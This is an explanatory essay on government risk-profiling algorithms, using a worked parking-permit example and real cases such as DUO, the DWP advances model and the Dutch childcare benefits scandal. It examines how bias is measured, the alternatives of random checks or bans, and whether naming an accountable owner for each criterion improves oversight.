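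A criterion can pass this test and still be unacceptable. According to Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026), the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit tested DUO's profile on random samples and found statistical support for only one criterion, distance to the parents' home. Algorithm Audit rejected that criterion too, because it was so closely tied to migration background.

### Why the hit rate isn't enough

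The software flagged 500 claims last year, 400 from the renters and 100 for addresses that already had two permits. Of these 500, 100 (20 percent) turned out to be false, compared with only about 5 percent of all claims. The head of parking could reasonably take this as proof that the points table works, and in a sense it does.

But the hit rate covers only people whom the software flagged. The renters' rate would be 18 percent whether false claims made up 3 percent or 40 percent of the claims from homeowners in the same position. Renting would be a good criterion if the homeowners' rate were 3 percent, but at 40 percent the inspectors would be visiting the wrong people. The city can find out the homeowners' rate only by visiting homeowners, whom the software never flags.

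More data of the same kind won't help. Ten years of hit rates would still include no homeowners with 55 points, and a model trained on those visits would have the same gap. The same kind of feedback loop affected the UK's visa list.

Random visits burden honest people, who received 720 of the 800 extra visits in the city's review. An organisation can spread this burden over time by reserving a small share of its checks for random cases every year. It should probably also spare those people any delay, which the city could do by issuing the permit first and visiting afterwards.

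### Measuring the effect on groups

Suppose 360 of the 1,200 people in the city's comparison (400 renters and 800 homeowners) are immigrants, and 240 of those immigrants rent. The software sends inspectors to the renters, so it inspects 67 percent of the immigrants but only 19 percent of the others, although renting is almost useless for predicting who is cheating.

The DWP published figures of this kind for its advances model, covering April 2024 to March 2025. The department paid out 1.4 million advances that year, worth £0.8 billion. Its model flags the riskiest requests, and a member of staff approves or refuses each one. The DWP compared how often the model flagged different groups and how often staff then refused the advance. A ratio of 2 means that a flag or refusal was twice as common as in the comparison group.

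| Group | Compared with | How often flagged | How often a flag led to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Ages 16–24 | Ages 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Ages 45–54 | Ages 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Ages 55–65 | Ages 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| People who reported an illness | People who didn't | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The DWP considers it a good sign when both ratios point the same way, as they do for young people. The ratios point in opposite directions for people aged 55 to 65, whom the model flagged far more often but staff were far less likely to refuse. The department concluded that the model wasn't working as well as expected for some age groups.

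The figures for non-UK nationals are harder to interpret. A flag was about as likely to lead to refusal for them as for UK nationals, which might seem fair. But suppose the model flags 10 in every 1,000 requests from UK nationals, and staff refuse 5 of those. At the DWP's ratios, it would flag about 23 in every 1,000 from non-UK nationals, and staff would refuse 11. That leaves 12 people whom the model flagged and staff approved, compared with 5. Equal hit rates can therefore go with very unequal burdens on honest people. (The 10 and the 5 are invented, because the DWP published only ratios.)

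The model flagged people aged 66 and over at 49 times the rate of the comparison group, but the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) advises caution because they made up only 0.1 percent of the data. Missing data is a more serious problem. Age was the only characteristic protected by equality law that the department could measure. Too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional equality questions, so it couldn't tell whether the model treated people differently by race, sex or disability.

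### When nobody has recorded the groups

European data protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, religion and health, so many organisations face the same problem as the DWP. One solution is to ask a national statistics office for totals, as DUO did. Statistics Netherlands gave it figures on students' origins without identifying anyone.

Holstege and colleagues tested another approach, a clustering tool that looks for unequal treatment without data on ethnicity. They used records of 298,882 students from 2014 and 2019. DUO's profile gave each student a score from 0 to 180 based on type of education, age and distance to the parents' home, and a score of 60 or more counted as high risk. The researchers analysed the two years separately. For 2014 they excluded 34,050 students whose risk category was unknown, leaving 214,599 for that year.

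The tool starts with all the students in one cluster and splits it into two, grouping students with similar education, age and distance. It then splits the cluster with the most mixed results, where some students are high risk and many others aren't, and repeats this until further splits would make the clusters too small. The researchers held back a fifth of the records to check that the differences between clusters weren't due to chance, because a program that searches for differences will nearly always find some.

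For 2014 the tool produced three clusters.

| Students in the cluster | Typical features | High risk | Estimated non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56,354 | University, aged 19–20, far from parents | 3% | 10% |
| 123,203 | Higher professional education | 19% | 17% |
| 35,042 | Vocational education, aged 15–18 or 25–50, close to parents | 50% | 41% |

The researchers estimated the last column themselves, after running the tool, from totals that Statistics Netherlands had supplied. In these estimates, the cluster with the most high-risk students also had the most students of non-European background, so the tool had identified the right cluster.

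This was a fairly easy test, though. The tool received only the three characteristics that DUO's profile used, so it was likely to rediscover the profile, which gave high scores to vocational students living near their parents. Without the totals, a reviewer would still have had to suspect that these students were more likely to have a migrant background. A Dutch official might well guess that, but the link could be much less obvious for a cluster built from purchases or phone records.

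The tool also compares how often students were classified as high risk, not how often they broke the rules. DUO had recorded outcomes for only 3,179 students. Holstege and colleagues recommend the tool as a starting point for experts and don't think it can establish unlawful discrimination by itself.

### Looking for a less harmful alternative

The city in the parking example can find an alternative with simple arithmetic. Instead of visiting all 400 renters, the inspectors could visit 400 people chosen at random from the same 1,200 renters and homeowners. They would expect to find about 69 false claims instead of 72. Each renter's chance of a visit would fall from 100% to one in three, and the inspectors would visit about 120 immigrants instead of 240.

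Learned models can have such alternatives too. *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025), from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes credit card lenders whose scoring models contributed to worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants. CFPB examiners rebuilt the models with the same learning algorithm and credit strategy, and used free software to search for versions with smaller gaps in outcomes. For most of the models, they found versions that appeared to reduce the gaps meaningfully and predict about as well as the originals. The CFPB doesn't name the lenders or give figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the gaps shrank.

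At car loan companies, the examiners found models that in some cases had more than a thousand inputs, many of them unusual in credit scoring. It was hard to monitor whether any of these, alone or in combination, stood in for race or another protected characteristic. The lenders hadn't adequately reviewed the inputs before choosing them. They kept any input that seemed to improve accuracy at all, without having to work out by how much. Some lenders had identified which inputs best predicted protected characteristics, but couldn't show a clear business reason for using them.

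The examiners told the lenders to write down the business need for each model, search for alternatives, and record why they chose the version they used. Some lenders had begun to do so by the time of the report.

That policy has since been reversed at the federal level. The examiners had relied partly on disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral criterion can be unlawful because of its effects. In April 2026 the bureau removed the "effects test" from its equal credit rules, effective 21 July, and declared that the underlying law doesn't recognise disparate impact, according to its page for *12 CFR Part 1002*. The bureau had already told Congress that it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead, according to the law firm Venable's note *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Examiners are unlikely to find such evidence when a lender kept an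 input only because nobody removed it.

Lenders still have some reason to look for alternatives because disparate impact applies under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*. But mortgage lenders have asked a federal court to block New Jersey's new rule, as Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. The federal change is also being challenged in at least two lawsuits. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed one on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the groups representing them.

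### Keeping, changing or removing a criterion

The head of parking removes the points for renting. In five lines, she records that nobody had approved the points, that the random visits found no clear difference between renters and homeowners, that the points doubled the number of immigrants visited, that a lottery would find nearly as many false claims, and that she will check the results next June. If renters complain about past delays, the city also has to decide what it owes them.

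The DWP gave several reasons for keeping its model and retraining it. A person makes every final decision, and people whom the model flags but staff approve typically wait only one day longer for their money. The department also found the model 2.9 times as effective as a random control sample at identifying fraudulent requests, and it saw "minimal concerns of discrimination" overall.

This review is more open than those most agencies publish, and the reasons have some weight. But the DWP counts a flag as correct whenever staff refuse the advance, even when they wrongly refuse an honest person. The one-day delay is also a median, so half of those people could have waited longer, and people usually ask for an advance because they are short of money.

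The DWP also reviewed the model's results rather than its criteria. The published assessment doesn't name the model's inputs, so readers can't tell which ones led it to flag so many people in their late fifties. Retraining the model might reduce those flags or create a new disparity for another group. The department promised to measure the results again after retraining, which is necessary because a retrained model in effect uses new criteria.

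A careful review can also lead an organisation to abandon the whole system. Amsterdam spent years trying to build a fair model, called Smart Check, to help detect welfare fraud, but dropped it after a pilot. Tests on old records can't fully predict how a model will perform on new applicants, so it makes sense to pilot a model on a small scale before relying on it. It also makes sense to agree beforehand on which results would stop the project, since a project is hard to abandon after years of work.

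Removing a system has risks too. The Netherlands Court of Audit gives the example of the Social Insurance Bank, which stopped using an algorithm to assess applications for personal care budgets. Staff then had to do more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

### The case for a ban

Amnesty International thinks governments should prohibit risk profiles in policing, migration and social security rather than review them. Its proposed ban covers simple rules as well as machine learning, and applies even if a person makes the final decision. It would cover DUO's profile, Rotterdam's welfare model and the DWP's advances model, but probably not parking permits.

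The argument begins with records about people, which reflect unequal treatment in work, housing and policing. Traces of that treatment are spread over so many variables that deleting a few proxies won't remove them. Amnesty says random samples don't solve this, because they correct for who gets checked but not for how a government defines and records a violation. A pattern in a random sample may also be a coincidence or have some other cause. Nobody has explained, for example, why being young should make a student more likely to misuse a grant.

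Amnesty also objects to profiles that do predict who breaks the rules. Most of the people they select are still honest, and the state treats them as suspects because they resemble others who broke a rule. A staff member who later clears them can't undo that. Amnesty concludes that the harm outweighs the doubtful benefits and agencies should select people at random instead. In May 2026, a Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism also called for fair alternatives such as random selection, after finding little convincing evidence that profiling works better.

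The main objection to random checks is that they burden more innocent people for each violation they find. If random checks find fraud in 10 of every 100 requests, a model that is 2.9 times as effective finds it in 29. Random checks would then burden 9 honest people for each fraud found, compared with between 2 and 3 for the model. The DWP similarly argues that targeting spares most claimants unnecessary checks.

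The strength of this reply depends on the system. In Rotterdam, random checks found a violation 21 percent of the time, and checks guided by the model would have found one about 31 percent of the time. That works out to roughly 4 honest people checked per violation with random selection and 2 with the model. The DWP's figure of 2.9 comes from its own evaluation, and its description of the control sample is unclear, saying only that it combined high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If that meant half of each, the figure could not have exceeded 2, so the department presumably sampled the same fraction of both.

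The reply also depends only on how many honest people are checked, regardless of who they are. Random checks can fall on anyone, whereas a profile can pick the same person every year. Amnesty argues that human rights law doesn't allow a government to trade one group's equal treatment for a better detection rate. A better hit rate won't change the mind of someone who accepts that principle, but someone who doesn't may find 2.9 convincing and still think Rotterdam's 1.5 is too low to justify investigators counting toothbrushes.

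Amnesty's criticism of the DUO audit applies to any criterion that nobody formally chose. DUO had no adequate record of why its profile used age, education and distance, or who had chosen them. Amnesty thinks this alone should have disqualified the criteria, and that Algorithm Audit was wrong to look for a statistical justification afterwards. Algorithm Audit replied that its standard also requires a clear and substantive relationship between a criterion and the risk, but Amnesty finds this requirement too vague.

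Amnesty is right that a later test can't justify the checks already made. If the random visits had shown that renters do make more false claims, the city would have had a reason to consider the points from then on, but that wouldn't have justified delaying the nurse's permit. Testing an undocumented criterion can still be useful, because the organisation learns what the criterion did to people and may need to know that to compensate them.

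There are also options between a full risk profile and purely random checks. Amnesty's definition covers selection based mainly on group probabilities, not on behaviour that gives a concrete sign of fraud. A car registered at another address is at least a fact about the claim itself, though in the nurse's case it was an innocent one. The city's lottery starts from facts like this and otherwise selects at random, so whether someone rents no longer affects who is checked.

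## Who should sign for the criteria, and does naming an owner work?

The head of parking could remove the points for renting because everyone agreed that the decision was hers. DUO had no adequate record of who had chosen its criteria. Naming a decision owner is meant to prevent this, but it achieves little unless the owner has some power over the system.

### What the owner must be able to do

The owner has to read a criterion before approving it. The head of parking needs to see the rule itself, such as "10 points if the claimant rents", rather than a label such as "risk-based targeting".

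She also has to be able to refuse a change and keep it out of the software. If a programmer can release a new points table without her approval, her role is only advisory. The simplest remedy is a release tool that rejects any change to the points or the cut-off until she has approved it.

The power to stop the system is separate from the power to sign for its criteria, and using it takes practice. Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, 45 people lost payments after the department had paused that kind of cancellation. The city could switch its flags off for an hour one morning and check that permits go out without delay.

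Finally, to get evidence, she needs money for random visits, some of a statistician's time and a contract that lets the city test its supplier's software. Without that evidence, she has to rely on what other people tell her when she signs.

The technical owner keeps the software running and can tell the head of parking what a change would involve, but he shouldn't decide whether renters deserve suspicion just because he can edit the file. The budget holder decides how many visits the city can afford. That can move the cut-off, so the head of parking should hear about a budget change before it takes effect. The vendor knows the product best and should supply the evidence for its settings, but it has no authority over the city's residents.

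Organisations often blur these roles. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency makes the owner of an IT system and an executive sponsor jointly responsible for the agency's own uses of AI, according to a statement collected by ANU Cybernetics at the Australian National University. Sharing the work makes sense, but someone still has to decide if the two disagree about a cut-off.

### A record for one criterion

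After the review, the city replaced the points for renting with a lottery. Its decision record fits on half a page.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Of the claims that score 55 points (car registration shows another address, claimant moved in less than six months ago), the software picks 400 a year at random for a visit |
| Reason | These claims are false much more often than most, and the inspectors can't visit them all |
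| Authority | By-law on checking addresses |
| Evidence | Last year's visits: about 17% of these claims were false, against 3% of the other unflagged claims |
| Approver | Head of parking, 12 June |
| Review date | Next June |
| Early review if | The by-law changes, leasing companies change where they register cars, or fewer than 10% of the visits find a false claim |

The last row matters because conditions can change within a year. Luck alone would almost never bring 17 percent down to 10 percent in 400 visits, so a result that low would mean that something had changed. The entry about leasing companies also gives inspectors a reason to report a street full of leased cars.

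Anyone who disagrees with the rule can see what to argue against. A resident might argue that 17 percent is too low to justify delaying the other 83 percent. The head of parking may reject his argument, but she can't reply that the computer chose him.

### Catching a patch or a new cut-off

The record describes the rule as it stood on the day the owner signed it. Change control keeps the software in line with that record. Before a new version goes live, someone runs last year's claims through both the old and new versions and lists every claim whose outcome differs. The owner then approves or refuses those differences.

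Suppose a team leader wants to lower the cut-off from 60 points to 55, which means changing one number in a settings file. Under the current rules, 500 residents would get a visit, 100 because they score 65 points and 400 by lottery. With the new cut-off, those 100 and all 1,200 residents who score 55 would get one, 1,300 in total. At 500 visits a year, the inspectors would need more than two and a half years to see them all, and there would be nobody left for the lottery. The head of parking can refuse the change before anyone has to wait.

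The same comparison would have revealed the exemption for northern postcodes during the postal strike, since every changed outcome would have been in the north of the city. She might well have approved the exemption, because a strike is a good reason for one, but she could have given it an end date.

Comparing the results of old and new code can't detect a change that happens outside the software. When Australia's Parliament changed "must" to "may", the code stayed the same, so a comparison would have shown no difference. Early-review triggers are meant for such cases.

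Canada's federal rules on automated decisions treat an older system as new, and therefore covered, if a department upgrades its analytical capabilities, applies it to different people or uses it for another service. Routine maintenance doesn't count, and neither does retraining a model if this "does not significantly impact" how it functions. That exemption is reasonable for security patches but risky for retraining. A retrained model can be as accurate as before and still pick different people, and the department will learn this only if it compares the old and new models' outcomes.

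### Choosing the person

The head of policy is the obvious candidate, because she knows what the by-law is for and usually has the authority to interpret it. But she works at a distance from applicants and may never meet a renter who has waited six weeks for a permit.

The head of operations meets them all the time, or at least his staff do. But his superiors probably judge him on how many cases his team gets through, so he always has a reason to set the cut-off wherever it keeps the inspectors busy. A risk officer has no such incentive, but if she approves the criteria, the organisation loses its independent check on them. She would also struggle to explain to a tenant why parking policy needs this particular rule.

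Committees are popular, and they bring useful knowledge. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that IT departments often ran Canada's early impact assessments, and that officials thought the quality improved when lawyers and subject specialists joined in. But when a committee approves a bad criterion, the problem of many hands returns, because it is hard to hold any one member responsible even if the minutes record the decision.

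For most public bodies, it is probably best for the head of policy to sign for the criteria after taking a committee's advice. The head of operations would have to send the head of policy any complaints, along with figures on how often staff override the system. The risk officer could block a release but not approve one. If the head of policy in a large department is too senior to read a points table, the person in charge of the programme is a better choice.

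### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and often demanded that they repay all their childcare benefit over small mistakes. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

From 2013 the authority's benefits office used a risk-classification model to help choose which applications to check. The model learned from past applications that officials had found correct or incorrect, and gave each new one a risk score. Officials then checked the applications with the highest scores. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), not having it raised the score, and the officials doing the checks were not told why the model had picked someone.

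The model was only one cause of the parents' trouble. Many came under suspicion because investigators were looking into their childcare agency, and the courts upheld the harsh repayment rule for years.

Nationality had some connection with the benefit, because applicants needed either Dutch nationality or lawful residence. But a non-Dutch applicant met this requirement by living in the country lawfully, and most of the people the indicator affected presumably did. An official who had to write down a reason for the indicator might have noticed this.

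The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in July 2020 that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. In December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and two other misuses of nationality data. It held the Minister of Finance legally responsible, as the person formally in charge of the data. Neither its findings nor the parliamentary inquiry of December 2020 named an official who approved the indicator. The inquiry concentrated on the treatment of parents and the political decisions behind it.

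The benefits office's managers could have removed nationality from the model earlier than October 2018, since they didn't need a new law to do it. The officials who checked applications couldn't remove it, and didn't know what had raised the scores. The office's lawyers couldn't remove it either. In 2017 one of them, Sandra Palmen, advised in a memo that the office had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her memo was about a fraud investigation rather than the model, but it shows how little a correct warning achieved when its author had no power to act on it.

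A decision owner might have approved the indicator anyway. After a widely reported benefit fraud in 2013, ministers and members of parliament wanted tougher checks, and an ambitious official might have signed gladly. But the official's reason would have been on file, so a lawyer could have challenged it and the official would have had to answer.

### What existing rules require

Several governments and regulators already require organisations to make someone responsible, but none of the four sets of rules below requires a named person to approve each criterion.

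| Rules for | Who is responsible | For what | Simple rules covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian federal departments | The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or another official | Impact assessment, testing and monitoring | Yes, if they replace or assist judgment |
| Australian federal agencies | An accountable use case owner | Impact assessment and monitoring | Apparently not |
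| UK banks that use approved internal models | A senior manager | The bank's framework for managing model risk | Partly |
| Organisations using high-risk AI in the EU | People assigned to oversee the system | Human oversight | No |

Canada has the longest experience. Its directive took effect in April 2019 and requires an impact assessment before a system goes live. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The risk answers can total up to 169 points, and the percentage scored determines the impact level, from I to IV. If the answers about these measures earn at least 80 percent of their maximum of 77 points, the tool deducts 15 percent from the risk score.

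Under the 2023 text from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, a Level III system required approval by the department's most senior official and a final decision by a human being. A Level II system required neither. A system with 90 risk points scores 53 percent, which makes it Level III. If it also earns 62 points for protective measures, its score falls to 76.5, or 45 percent, and it becomes Level II. The deduction rewards good practice, but it can also remove the requirement for the senior official's approval. Officials who don't know the answer to a question have to pick the option with the lowest score, so not knowing about a risk makes the system look safer.

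Compliance started slowly. Departments had published five assessments by the time of the directive's third review in 2022. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, notes that the directive covered only systems developed or bought after April 2020, and that the pandemic had diverted staff. It also suggests that many institutions might not have known about the rules. The Secretariat had disciplined nobody. Departments had published 18 assessments by April 2024 (Western News, 2024) and 22 by that August (Kaye, 2024, *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*).

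It is hard to say how many assessments there should have been. Canada's first federal AI register, published in November 2025, lists 409 systems. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found in *Bureaucratic Silences* that 86 percent were for internal use, and many of those probably need no assessment. The register fields they describe include a system's developer and vendor, but not a responsible official. They warn that such registers can turn accountability into "a performative compliance exercise".

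The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) aimed to "increase and verify" compliance, which suggests that the Secretariat had done little verification before. It proposed that the responsible assistant deputy minister approve each assessment and sign a report confirming that the system met the directive's requirements. It also proposed asking departments whether a system's rules were directly relevant to the decision, and whether any variables could stand in for protected characteristics. These are the right questions, but a department can give a single answer for a large number of rules. The June 2025 amendments strengthened "senior-level accountability", according to the Government of Canada, and departments now have to approve their assessments as well as update them. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according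 to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting an American risk framework to Canada.

Even a completed assessment can miss what matters to the people affected. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the assessment of Canada's visa triage system with discussions on Reddit, where applicants were trying to work out the criteria from one another's results. The assessment didn't adequately capture the waiting and uncertainty that weighed heavily on them.

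**Australia** introduced its requirement more recently. The current version of the *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025), from the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), took effect on 15 December 2025 and covers most federal agencies. Each use of AI within its scope must have an accountable owner, whose name and email address go into an internal register. Under the DTA's *Standard for accountability*, the owner carries out an impact assessment, monitors the system and repeats the assessment when necessary. For high-risk uses, the register must also give the dates of the last and next reviews.

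Agencies can split the owner's role between several people, and owners can delegate their tasks. The standard doesn't mention any power to refuse a criterion or stop a system. It also lists only four types of technology for the register: generative AI, machine learning, natural language processing and computer vision. Robodebt divided a year's income by 26, and the Targeted Compliance Framework applies fixed rules, so it isn't clear that either would need an owner under the policy, which was introduced after both had failed.

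Since March 2016, top managers at **British banks** have each had a written statement of their responsibilities. If a bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine the manager personally, provided they can show that he or she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, extended this to models in May 2024. Under its principles, banks that use their own approved models to calculate how much capital they need must make a senior manager responsible for managing model risk across the bank. The PRA also asks them to consider similar controls for complex decision rules that don't count as models, whereas under the American guidance, SR 26-2, each bank largely decides how to handle such tools. The senior manager is responsible for the overall framework, though, and may never see an individual cut-off.

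The EU's AI Act puts duties on both the organisations that build high-risk systems and those that use them. Under Article 26, users must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. This comes fairly close to a power to stop the system, but the overseer doesn't have to approve its criteria. The Act generally doesn't cover rules that people wrote by hand.

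These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, education and migration, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Types of system already lawfully on the market by the relevant date can generally continue under the old rules until their design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities have a separate deadline. As with Canada's exemption for minor retraining, much depends on what counts as significant.

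The amending law makes it easier for an owner to get evidence of bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets organisations that use AI process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect bias, though nobody has to run such a check. Its preamble gives risk scores for public permits as an example of tools that can exclude certain groups.

### Does a name change behaviour?

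The evidence on whether naming an owner works is thin, and none of it comes from organisations that assigned owners to some systems and not to others. When the PRA evaluated its regime for senior managers in 2020, about 95 percent of respondents reported a positive effect on behaviour. They were describing their own industry to their regulator, so their answers are weak evidence that the regime works.

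Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed psychology experiments on accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They found that people think more carefully if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify how they reached it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. People who learn this only after committing themselves tend to defend what they have already done. So before the head of parking approves a rule, she should know that an auditor will ask her about it. Asking her to take ownership of a ten-year-old system and vouch for it is more likely to produce excuses.

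Canada's early experience shows that naming an owner can achieve little by itself. The directive made a senior official responsible from the start, but few assessments appeared and nobody was disciplined.

Critics expect owners to sign without reading, and some will, especially if they have to approve something like Rotterdam's 315 variables in one afternoon. Grouping the variables would help, as would excluding any input whose purpose the owner can't explain. Auditors can check whether owners review what they sign by asking them to justify three randomly chosen criteria without notes, or by counting the requests they have refused. If an owner has approved 200 changes and refused none, auditors should look more closely, though the staff may simply have proposed good changes.

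A second worry is that the owner becomes a scapegoat, or what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. One British case shows both sides of this. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform, and many couldn't use their accounts. The PRA later fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, partly because he hadn't made sure that TSB got enough assurance that its main supplier was ready. It seems fair to hold him to that, since he was senior enough to demand more evidence. But other people had also worked on the move and approved it, and he was the only individual the regulators fined. (TSB itself paid £48.65 million.)

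The best protection is to record what the owner asked for as well as what she signed. If the head of parking requested money for random visits and the council refused, the file should include both the request and the refusal. She is then responsible for the points table, and the councillors for the missing evidence. The owner should also have the power to stop the system.

Approvals can also delay urgent repairs. If the software is withholding permits from people in hospital, the repair shouldn't have to wait for the head of parking to return from holiday. But hasty repairs can introduce new errors, and one of the errors in Australia's compliance software came from the repair of earlier ones. The city can let any duty manager pause a rule immediately, since the main effect is that some people get their permits without a visit. A programmer can then release an emergency fix with the duty manager's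 agreement and run the comparison on old claims the next day. The fix expires after 14 days unless the head of parking or her deputy approves it, and the rule stays paused until one of them does.
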